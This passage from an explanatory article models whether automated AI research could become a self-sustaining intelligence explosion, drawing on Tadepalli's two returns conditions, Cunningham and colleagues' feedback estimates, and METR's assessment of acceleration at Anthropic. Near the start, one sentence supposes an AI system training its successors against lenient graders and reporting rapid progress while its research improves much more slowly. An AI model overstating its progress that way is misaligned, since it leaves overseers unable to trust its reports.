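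Reed also told Transformer that a lack of data would slow the automation of AI research itself, because designing experiments or running huge computing clusters takes experience that nobody has written down. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for AI developers, described a similar shortage of expert attackers, whom the company needs in order to train models to resist one kind of attack.

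Davidson's best answer is that AI companies do AI research, so they can see where their systems fail and build training tasks that target those failures. He accepts that a shortage of data could significantly delay full automation, but an explosion would begin only after companies had overcome that shortage. Companies would still need to know whether each new model was really better. Reed cites a finding that, on a popular programming test, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. An AI system that trained its successors against such graders could report rapid progress while its research improved much more slowly.

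## What changes when AI does only part of the research

The returns to software research, *r*, are a suitable measure when people do all the research or AI does all of it. AI companies in 2026 are somewhere in between, where a single *r* can mislead because work that only people can do limits how much AI can speed up the rest.

Suppose a laboratory's staff divide their time equally between tasks AI can do and tasks it can't, and every project needs the same mix of both. If AI does its half instantly and for free, the staff can spend all their time on the other half and finish twice as many projects. Making the AI more efficient after that doesn't increase the number of projects they can finish. Even an *r* of 3 wouldn't keep progress accelerating, because research effort has stopped growing.

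But AI also becomes able to do more tasks over time, which frees people to work on those that remain. Whether partly automated research can accelerate itself therefore depends on how fast the set of tasks that need humans shrinks and how fast AI researchers get cheaper to run.

### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli models AI research as a large set of tasks, all of which people can do and some of which AI can do. The tasks are complements, meaning that extra work on one only partly makes up for too little work on another. The number of people and the number of chips running AI researchers are fixed.

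In this model, capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much useful work a chip does on those tasks. These definitions differ slightly from everyday use. If an AI system starts writing better code at the same cost, Tadepalli counts that as a gain in efficiency, because the system could already do the task.

Efficiency gains alone eventually run into a ceiling. If AI did its tasks in unlimited quantities, total research effort would be:

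ceiling = *L* ÷ *h*^(1/(1−σ))

*L* is the number of human researchers, *h* is the share of tasks that only people can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Nobody has estimated σ for AI research, so Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of the wider economy. The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of what the human researchers could do alone.

| Share of tasks that only people can do | Ceiling if tasks can't replace each other (σ = 0) | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
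|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 10% | 10 | 370 |
| 1% | 100 | 134,000 |

The ceiling rises steeply as the human share falls. An explosion can therefore happen in this model without full automation, as long as the human share keeps shrinking fast enough.

Capability gains alone don't keep raising research output either. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips for AI to do the work of 1,000 more. Once AI can do half the tasks, the company gets the work of 2,000 researchers, which is the most its people and chips can supply. If AI then learns the other half, the company spreads the same chips over more tasks, and total output stays the same.

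### Two conditions in place of one

Both limits depend on *A*, which here stands for the general level of AI technology. When *A* rises by 1%, each chip does η% more research and the share of human-only tasks shrinks by μ%. In the long run, the supply of AI labour grows in proportion to *A*^η, and the ceiling set by human tasks grows in proportion to *A*^(μ/(1−σ)). Research effort can grow no faster than the slower of the two.

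Putting each limit into Jones's equation gives two possible long-run growth rates:

- *A* grows at a rate proportional to *A*^(λη−β) if the supply of AI labour is the limit.
- *A* grows at a rate proportional to *A*^(λμ/(1−σ)−β) if human tasks are the limit.

Progress keeps accelerating only if both exponents are positive. Dividing by β turns this into two conditions:

efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

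capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The efficiency returns are *r*, applied to the cost of running AI researchers. The capability returns are the number of times the human ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A surplus in one can't make up for a shortfall in the other, so looking only at *r* would overstate the chance of an explosion.

### How fast the human share shrinks

Measuring capability directly would require a list of all AI research tasks and a record of which ones AI can do. Anthropic has something like this, a rating of how far AI has taken over each of 378 categories of work, but it has published only totals. Tadepalli therefore uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast the human share shrinks.

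A model's horizon is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The simplifying assumption is that the model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. A longer horizon then automates more of the work, by an amount that depends on how researchers' hours are split between short and long tasks.

METR has timed skilled people on 96 of its longer test tasks. Above four hours, the task lengths roughly fit a Pareto distribution, in which each doubling of length leaves the same fraction of the hours in longer tasks. The fitted exponent of 1.31 makes that fraction 40%, so each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do.

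According to METR (2026), the horizon of leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or about 2.8 doublings a year. Some of that growth came from larger training runs, which would stop growing on a fixed stock of chips. Using Whitfill and colleagues' estimates, Tadepalli attributes 46% of the horizon growth to software, which leaves about 1.3 doublings a year. At that rate, the human share of the work falls by 69% a year. If people did half the work today, they would do about 16% of it after one year and 5% after two.

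The capability returns compare this decline with the growth of research effort:

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

Here 1.93 is the annual growth of the time horizon and 0.86 is the annual growth of staff at AI companies, both in log points, and 0.39 is 1 − σ. Tadepalli's more precise figure is 3.45. To meet the condition, the human share would have to fall by only about 28% a year.

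That is a wide margin, but the 60% figure comes from only 15 tasks, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. METR estimates that 31 tasks in its collection would take eight hours or more, and people have completed only five of them under timed conditions. Much AI research involves projects that last weeks or months, so Tadepalli has to assume that the same pattern continues that far. If the fit starts at one hour instead of four, each doubling of the horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work, and the capability returns fall to about 1.4. If tasks also can't replace each other at all, the returns fall to about 0.5.

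The test tasks also have a clearer scope than most research and are usually scored automatically, so AI may take over real projects more slowly than its time horizon suggests.

The speed of the trend matters less. METR's previous set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, and the new set gives 196 days for the whole period since 2019. Even at 196 days, the capability returns would be about 2.3. The newest models are harder to measure because METR has few tasks left that they fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of regularly updated results, also warns that METR may skip some models.

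### Efficiency as the tighter constraint

Tadepalli calculates the returns for efficiency by dividing the combined estimate of 2.5× a year by the growth in staff. In log points, this is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to keep up the pace.

To see how uncertain this is, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on the published evidence.

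| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of draws. Tadepalli considers this result more robust than the 49% because it doesn't depend on whether either number is above 1.

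The capability estimate is less certain than its central value suggests. The median across the draws is only 2.01, because the ranges for the Pareto exponent and σ extend much further below their central values than above them.

The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, because none of the draws in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The growth of research effort accounts for the next largest share, 11%. The separate shares don't add up to 100% because some of the uncertainty comes from combinations of inputs.

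### Why 49% is not a probability

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as even odds of an explosion. The figure is a share of draws from ranges that one researcher chose to cover the published estimates, and different reasonable choices would change it.

For example, the efficiency returns would rise from 1.07 to about 1.24 if we dropped the lowest of the four efficiency estimates, 1.1× a year, and gave its weight to the other two training estimates. They would fall to 0.80 if we counted experiment compute as part of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill do. The periods also don't match, since the price data cover April 2024 to November 2025 and the staff figures go back to late 2022.

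The model also leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments, which would make an explosion less likely.

The model also leaves out superhuman ability. If an AI system became better than any person at choosing what to study, the model would count this only as greater efficiency at that task, so it can't represent an explosion driven by research taste far beyond the human level. It doesn't cover full automation either, which some forecasters expect within a few years, because in the model some tasks always remain for people.

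Tadepalli concludes from the gap between the two returns that a government that wanted to prevent an explosion could focus on slowing efficiency progress. In the model, cutting the efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough. The advice to target efficiency is more useful than the 6% figure, because with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52, the cut needed could be zero or more than half.

### Adding up the feedback loops

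In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough. They draw AI research as a diagram with arrows between the things that affect each other, and give each arrow its own elasticity.

A loop usually passes through several arrows, and its strength is the product of their elasticities. Suppose a 1% increase in algorithmic efficiency raises AI capability by 2%, each 1% increase in capability raises research effort by 0.4%, and each 1% increase in effort makes new improvements arrive 0.5% faster. The loop's strength is 2 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.4. Past improvements also affect later ones directly, and if that effect contributes 0.5, the total is 0.9. Progress keeps accelerating only when the total is above 1, so in this example the acceleration would die out.

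In Jones's notation, the direct route contributes 1 − β, and the route through AI capability contributes λ × *u* × *s*. Here *u* is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and *s* is how much capability rises when algorithms become more efficient. The condition is:

(1 − β) + λ × *u* × *s* > 1

Subtracting 1 − β from both sides leaves λ × *u* × *s* > β. Dividing by β gives:

*r* × *u* × *s* > 1

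In the simplest model of full automation, *u* × *s* is 1, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. This gives the usual condition that *r* must exceed 1. When AI only assists people, *u* × *s* is probably smaller, so *r* has to be higher.

The equation also allows *u* to change over time. Each further gain in capability adds more to research effort if AI takes over more important parts of research, and less if people, experiments or data become the limiting input.

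### Why each gain must add 15%

Cunningham and colleagues put *r* at 1, assuming that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale built on the method Ho and colleagues used to combine 38 tests. A model's score rises by 6.5 units when algorithmic efficiency increases about 2.7-fold (one log point). This assumes that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equal proportional increase in training compute would.

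With these values, the condition becomes 1 × *u* × 6.5 > 1, so *u* must exceed about 0.15. This means each additional unit on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one unit higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than that amount.

This threshold follows from the research effort each unit requires. Raising the index by one unit takes roughly 15% more efficiency, and when *r* is 1, research effort must grow by the same 15% to keep up the pace. If the new model increases research effort by less than that, the next unit takes longer to reach.

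Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time hadn't clearly shown any productivity gain from AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 units higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a later survey, Anthropic staff estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 units is about 9% per unit, which is below the threshold. Reaching 15% per unit would have taken an almost 12-fold gain.

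The paper calls the fourfold estimate very likely too high. Even if it is right, it describes the productivity of people, who are only one input to research. If people's work has a weight of one-third, as Ho and Whitfill assume, making them four times as productive raises total research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per unit.

However, an average over 16 units could hide a recent increase. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 units and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but the recent rate would be 17%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

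The threshold also depends on *r*. At Ho's later guess that efficiency improves tenfold each year, *r* would be about 2.1 and each unit would need to add only 7%, so the 9% estimate would be above the threshold. A faster rise in research effort would lower *r* and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months, so the assumed threefold annual increase in effort may already be too low.

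Another way to estimate *u* is to multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by the value of making them more capable. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from earlier Epoch studies that one more unit on the index is worth as much as running roughly 15% to 30% more copies. At 30%, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, and at 15% even the whole budget would fall slightly short. No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest that it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

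### What the calibration leaves out

The calculation includes only changes in how capable each AI researcher is and holds the efficiency of running them fixed. In an extension of the model, AI also improves the algorithms that run AI, so the same chips can do more research. This second feedback loop adds to the first, so together they could pass the threshold even if neither would alone.

METR found signs that the second loop is weak for now. It paid for an AI agent to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and compared its progress with that of people. Human work cost an estimated $2,500 or so for each 1% gain in speed. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress mostly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. The comparison uses a single run of the agent on one task, so a newer model or a better-organised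 search could give a different result.

An acceleration could also stay narrow. AI might become very good at tasks with quick, reliable tests, such as making code faster, without improving as much at work that is hard to grade. If these skills are enough to improve algorithms, efficiency could accelerate with little effect on the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration, though one narrow discovery, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, could quickly broaden the acceleration.

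In a later note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft. They are least sure how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress. They list several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fade, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

### Data that companies could release

AI companies could fill many of these gaps without revealing how their models work. The table lists the main requests in Cunningham and colleagues' paper and what each would help measure.

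| What companies could publish | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Computing power used to train models since 2024, including post-training | how fast algorithmic efficiency grows |
| Efficiency gains at several sizes of training run | how much better algorithms raise capability, apart from larger training runs |
| Staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately | how fast human research effort grows |
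| Spending on experiments and on running AI for research, by field and over time | each input's share of research effort, and possible bottlenecks |
| Total research spending each year, with an index of input prices | total research effort, by a separate method |
| Randomised trials of how much more people achieve with a better model | *u*, the effect of capability on research effort |
| How well AI working alone, people, and mixed teams do on real training problems for a given cost | the same effect, including work that AI does without people |

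The trials would be most valuable for the 15% test, because *u* is the only one of the three factors for which the paper has almost no evidence. For Tadepalli's efficiency condition, the most useful figure would be how quickly the cost of running a model falls at a fixed level of performance. A company could measure this on its own models instead of inferring it from prices.

### Feedback from other fields and from revenue

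Real AI companies also benefit from better chips and rising revenue. Davidson and colleagues include both in a network of research fields, where progress or automation in one field can make research in another more productive.

Two feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain themselves can sustain each other. Suppose that software and chip design each have a total feedback of 0.8. If a 1% improvement in either one also speeds up improvements in the other by 0.25%, the combined feedback is 1.05, and both accelerate. If the link between them is 0.15 instead, the combined feedback is 0.95, and both slow down. When the fields differ in strength, progress accelerates if the dominant eigenvalue of the table of links, which measures how strongly the whole network amplifies itself, is above 1.

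More capable AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips for training, and larger training runs make AI more capable. This loop could matter even if software stopped improving. So far, though, AI companies have paid for their growth largely with investors' money. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the strength of the loop therefore depends partly on what investors expect.

Davidson and colleagues also find that tasks left to people don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough, which agrees with Tadepalli's capability condition. But their simulation, which reaches a singularity within six years, starts with software research fully automated, so it doesn't show how soon partly automated research would lead to a singularity.

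### Why the verdicts differ

The three papers hold different things fixed and ask different questions.

| | Held fixed | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | human researchers, chips for running AI | would recent trends eventually produce an explosion? | both conditions hold in 49% of draws |
| Cunningham and colleagues, main calibration | human researchers, chips, data | is the feedback strong enough now? | about 9% per unit, below the required 15% |
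| Davidson and colleagues | the levels of automation in the simulation | what follows if AI does all software research and 5% of research elsewhere? | a singularity within six years |

All three results could be correct at once. The feedback could be too weak today, grow as AI takes over more tasks, and become explosive once better chips and higher revenue also contribute.

Tadepalli's model and the extended model by Cunningham and colleagues differ on whether efficiency can make up for slow progress in capability because their conditions cover different periods. Cunningham and colleagues add up the effects of small improvements at one moment, when more of either kind still helps, so a loop through running efficiency can make up for a weak loop through capability. Tadepalli follows the process to its long-run limit, by which time the slower of the two has become the bottleneck, so efficiency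 can't make up for slow progress in capability. A company could therefore see its progress accelerate for a while even though one of Tadepalli's conditions fails.

Both papers also arrive at an *r* close to 1, but from different inputs. Tadepalli divides a slower rate of efficiency progress by staff growth alone, while Cunningham and colleagues divide a faster rate by the combined growth of staff and chips. If Tadepalli used Cunningham and colleagues' threefold growth in research effort, the efficiency returns would fall from 1.07 to 0.84. If Cunningham and colleagues used Tadepalli's staff growth, their *r* would rise to about 1.28, and the productivity gain required from each unit of capability would fall from 15% to 12%.

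## The speed-ups measured inside AI companies

Most estimates of *r* rely on public data, because AI companies keep their figures private. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine some of its figures, and METR concluded that AI was probably speeding up the company's progress a great deal. This is limited evidence about *r*, because AI can double the pace of research once without starting a self-sustaining loop.

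### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to a summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR received no payment from Anthropic but had free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. The benchmark scores covered unreleased models, which METR did not ask to try itself.

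Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most, but not all, of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Those who reached this conclusion would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its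 models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could still reflect a single jump in the spring, after which Anthropic carried on at its old pace. A lasting change in pace looks more likely once the newer, unreleased models are included. But Anthropic also had a rather slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

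METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but with AI they now try far more of them.

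Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove private information, and METR writes that the redactions cover "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". They include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would help most in estimating *r*. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster.

The company's own estimate was close to METR's. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, in a private version the company gave a central estimate only slightly under two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

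### What companies report about their own research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published before METR arrived, reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude was writing more than 80% of that code by May. The company warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a standard test where a model tries to make a small training program run faster, the average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

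Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to convert the eightfold increase in code into an increase in research output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, their output in the Cobb–Douglas function rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The result stays between 2.75 and 2.91 under a wide range of assumptions about how well code substitutes for other work. It is more sensitive to code quality. If AI needs 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, as a rough estimate from an earlier METR trial suggests, the gain falls to about twofold.

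Anthropic also had Claude rate how much of the company's research AI does, using about 15,000 tasks drawn from internal records, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the work entirely alone.

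OpenAI's figures show a similar growth in use. The top tenth of its researchers by AI use went from about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day in early summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some were using $23,000 a day by November. The agents could finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. OpenAI also counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each human workday in its research organisation. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this measures how long the agents run, not what they discover.

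Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said in an interview about a month later that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile, though he spoke later and did not quantify the effect.

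Much of what the companies publish concerns the amount of research effort, the denominator of *r*. Rapid growth in agent use is therefore good evidence of automation, but it doesn't by itself indicate high returns.

### How the pace can double and then slow

Suppose a laboratory's software efficiency doubles once a year, with staff and chips growing just fast enough to sustain that pace. A new AI system then takes over some research tasks and raises total research effort by a fixed multiple, enough to double the pace. The system never learns more tasks or gets cheaper to run, and staff and chips keep growing at their old rate.

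In Jones's equation, with a difficulty parameter β of 0.5, the pace of progress doubles at first. But the laboratory then uses up the easier improvements faster, while its effort grows no faster than before. After a year, the pace has fallen to about one and a half times its original level, and it continues to fall toward that level.

The pace after this one-time boost is the same whether *r* is 0.8 or 1.5. But *r* affects how much extra effort the laboratory needs to keep the pace doubled, as the last two columns show.

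| Time since the AI arrived | Pace after a one-time boost | AI's multiple of effort needed to hold double pace, if *r* is 0.8 | The same, if *r* is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 2.0× | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| 1 year | 1.5× | 13 | 4 |
| 2 years | 1.3× | 32 | 6 |
| 3 years | 1.2× | 76 | 10 |

An observer can't distinguish these cases from a single comparison between two periods, such as METR's, without also knowing how much effort had grown. In the example, the combined effort from staff and chips grows 2.4-fold each year if *r* is 0.8, and 1.6-fold if *r* is 1.5.

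A second speed-up would not be conclusive either, because it could happen with an *r* well below 1 if AI was still taking over new tasks. If tasks can't replace each other, increasing the share that AI does from half to nine-tenths multiplies the maximum output of a fixed staff by five. In that case, the pace would start to fall once AI had taken over every task it could.

If efficiency grew faster than total research effort, including the work of AI and the chips used for experiments, that would be evidence that *r* is above 1. The faster growth would also have to last, because a year of rapid progress at Anthropic could be an early burst like Stockfish's.

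AI progress has also sped up before without much help from AIs doing research. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before, and the change came roughly when reasoning models arrived. Nearly all of METR's baseline, which starts in March 2024, falls within that faster period, so the new acceleration comes on top of the earlier one. Still, the earlier one shows that a new training method can nearly double the pace. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists other explanations for a jump at Anthropic, including catching up with competitors and an unusually large increase in training compute. METR's later access makes the compute explanation unlikely.

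The absence of a speed-up is just as hard to interpret. If AI has not yet replaced much research labour at Google DeepMind, the company's steady pace is compatible with an *r* of either 0.5 or 2.

### How much of the speed-up came from chips

METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but not in the computing power used for research. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that faster growth in research computing power accounts for a large part of the gain.

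If AI lets researchers test ten ideas in the time one used to take, chips for running those tests become more valuable, so a sensible company gives its researchers more chips. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If AI makes labour *K* times as productive and the company also increases its research chips *K*-fold, progress becomes *K* times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, only 55% of that gain comes directly from AI, and the rest comes from the extra chips.

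Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, applies this to METR's 80% and attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI, 36% to research chips and 20% to other causes. Crediting AI with 80% of a doubling gives a 1.74-fold speed-up (2^0.8), while crediting it with 44% gives 1.36-fold. The lower figure is the better guide to what the same AI would have achieved on a fixed stock of research chips, which is the case that matters for a software-only explosion.

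The argument assumes that the price of extra chips doesn't depend on how many a company buys. If the price rises steeply with quantity, Anthropic would have added fewer chips, and AI's share would be larger. For that share to reach 80%, the cost of additional computing power would have to rise about 2.5-fold each time the quantity doubled. Anthropic could also have moved chips to its researchers from training or from serving customers, which would work for a while even if its total were fixed. Nobody outside the company knows how many chips its researchers gained, so the 36% is inferred from what a company ought to do.

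Ordinary growth in computing power also raises research input, even if AI contributes nothing. Kwa notes that computing power has been tripling each year, which at Greenblatt's weight multiplies research input by about 1.6 annually. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while AI made researchers 3.5 times as productive, research input would rise about fivefold, and AI would account for a factor of two. A company's research might therefore accelerate for years and still slow down once the company stopped buying chips.

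### From twice the pace to an explosion

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, drew some of the boldest conclusions from it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that capability depends on both software and training compute, and since growth in training compute did not speed up, software progress must have sped up by more than overall progress did, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. The growth rates in earlier studies support this. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year and software efficiency used to grow threefold a year, efficiency must now be growing 3.3 times as fast (in doublings per year) for the overall rate of progress to double. If efficiency used to grow tenfold a year, it must now be growing 2.6 times as fast.

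Cotra then allows for the compute that experiments need. If labour and experiment compute count equally, making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Improvements also get harder to find, so the boost from AI must keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that the current boost to researchers is about tenfold. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelvefold on average. However, Brinsa reports that they voted with emoji on Slack and that METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

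The subtitle of Cotra's essay refers to superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds". Whether it compounds is the point in dispute, and the essay's reasoning explains why it might not. If a tenfold boost stays at ten, the speed-up fades, as in the table.

The boost may well be growing, however. In March, the median answer in a poll of Anthropic's research staff was a fourfold gain in output. A rise from fourfold to twelvefold in about seven months would be roughly 6.6-fold a year. With labour counting for half, total effort would rise about 2.6-fold a year from AI alone, slightly more than the example needs to sustain a doubled pace when *r* is 0.8. It is doubtful that both polls were accurate, given how differently Anthropic ran them. But if they were, progress could stay fast or accelerate further for a while even with an *r* below 1. Cotra could therefore be right about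 the coming year even if this is not an explosion that would continue with a fixed supply of chips.

Using METR's figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had multiplied Anthropic's pace by 1.7. This is close to the 1.74 that comes from taking 80% of a doubling (2^0.8). Even the most aggressive version of the group's earlier model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November 2026. The unexpectedly large effect was a good reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner.

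It is a weaker reason to expect an explosion afterwards. One of the group's simplest forecasts assumes the recent pace continues without further acceleration, and still predicts an AI better than the best human researchers by the end of 2027. Another extends Anthropic's ratings of how much work AI leads. Neither forecast assumes a particular value of *r*. A third method, a toy model by Davidson, gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if a software-only singularity happens, so it assumes high enough returns.

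Lifland and colleagues come closer to measuring the feedback by asking how much each additional unit on the capability index speeds up research. They infer that this effect has recently been growing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at about 9% per unit, below the required 15%, but their estimate is an average and could hide such a rise. The size of the increase depends on how much AI was already helping a year ago. Lifland and colleagues' full model also gives slower forecasts when it has to match an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November. How the speed-up changed between those dates matters as much as the latest figure, but there is little public evidence about it.

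The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel relies more on an analogy with mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he takes the companies' figures as evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research, and AI's recent success with famous mathematical problems as a preview of what comes next. Mathematicians value new concepts as well as proofs, but AI companies mainly want a training method that works. Patel thinks that suits AI's strengths, persistence and combining ideas from neighbouring fields. He cites an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier.

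If researchers have missed many good ideas of this sort, AI could find them quickly, and the pace might increase by far more than a factor of two. But those overlooked ideas would run out, and *r* depends on how hard the next ones are to find after that. The analogy is also weaker where chips are scarce, because checking a proof takes little compute, while testing a training method may take a large experiment. Patel's argument is therefore better evidence that AI will soon do the research than that each round of improvement will make the next one faster.

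Ramez Naam argued the opposite in September, before METR published its findings. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress much faster than nearly any other technology, and he calls for better data. He also argued that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's assessment has since made that claim hard to defend, at least for Anthropic.

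Naam's claim that the loop is too weak to sustain itself holds up better, because one faster year doesn't show that it can. He also argues that companies may need better AI just to keep up their current pace. Cotra uses the same mechanism to get from a ninefold boost to a tenfold one, but she and Naam differ on how quickly AI's contribution will grow. Naam's estimate that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak is less certain, because it relies on data from before September. If AI's contribution rose as sharply in 2026 as METR suspects, the loop could be considerably closer to sustaining itself.

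### Measurements that would bear on *r*

A company could estimate *r* almost directly from its definition. Each time its algorithmic efficiency doubled, it would record its cumulative research effort, including staff, AI labour and experiment compute. If that total rose by a factor of 1.7 between one doubling and the next, *r* would be about 1.3, while a factor of 2.4 would put *r* at about 0.8. Measuring several doublings in a row would help show whether the ratio was steady or reflected a temporary burst of progress.

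OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers agent use relative to labour costs, experiments and an internal capability index, so it includes some of the data on research inputs and efficiency needed to estimate *r*. Efficiency is the easier of the two, since companies already track it, but they would have to measure it separately from the capability index, which also rises when training runs get larger. Companies have not published a long enough record of experiment compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reporting of the company's computing power, but its first figures cover a single week in July, which is too short to show growth.

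The hardest part is converting AI labour into the same units as human labour. Counting agent hours gives a productive hour the same weight as a wasted one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used a more direct method. It randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same training script run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on one task with a clear score, which much research lacks. Repeating the experiment with each new model on a range of tasks would show whether AI's contribution was growing fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of research.

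METR has already seen Anthropic's headcount, its AI use and its estimates of algorithmic progress. If an evaluator with that access also had a record of experiment compute, it could calculate *r* and publish only that ratio, without revealing the company's methods or the size of its gains.

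## How fast and how far an acceleration could go

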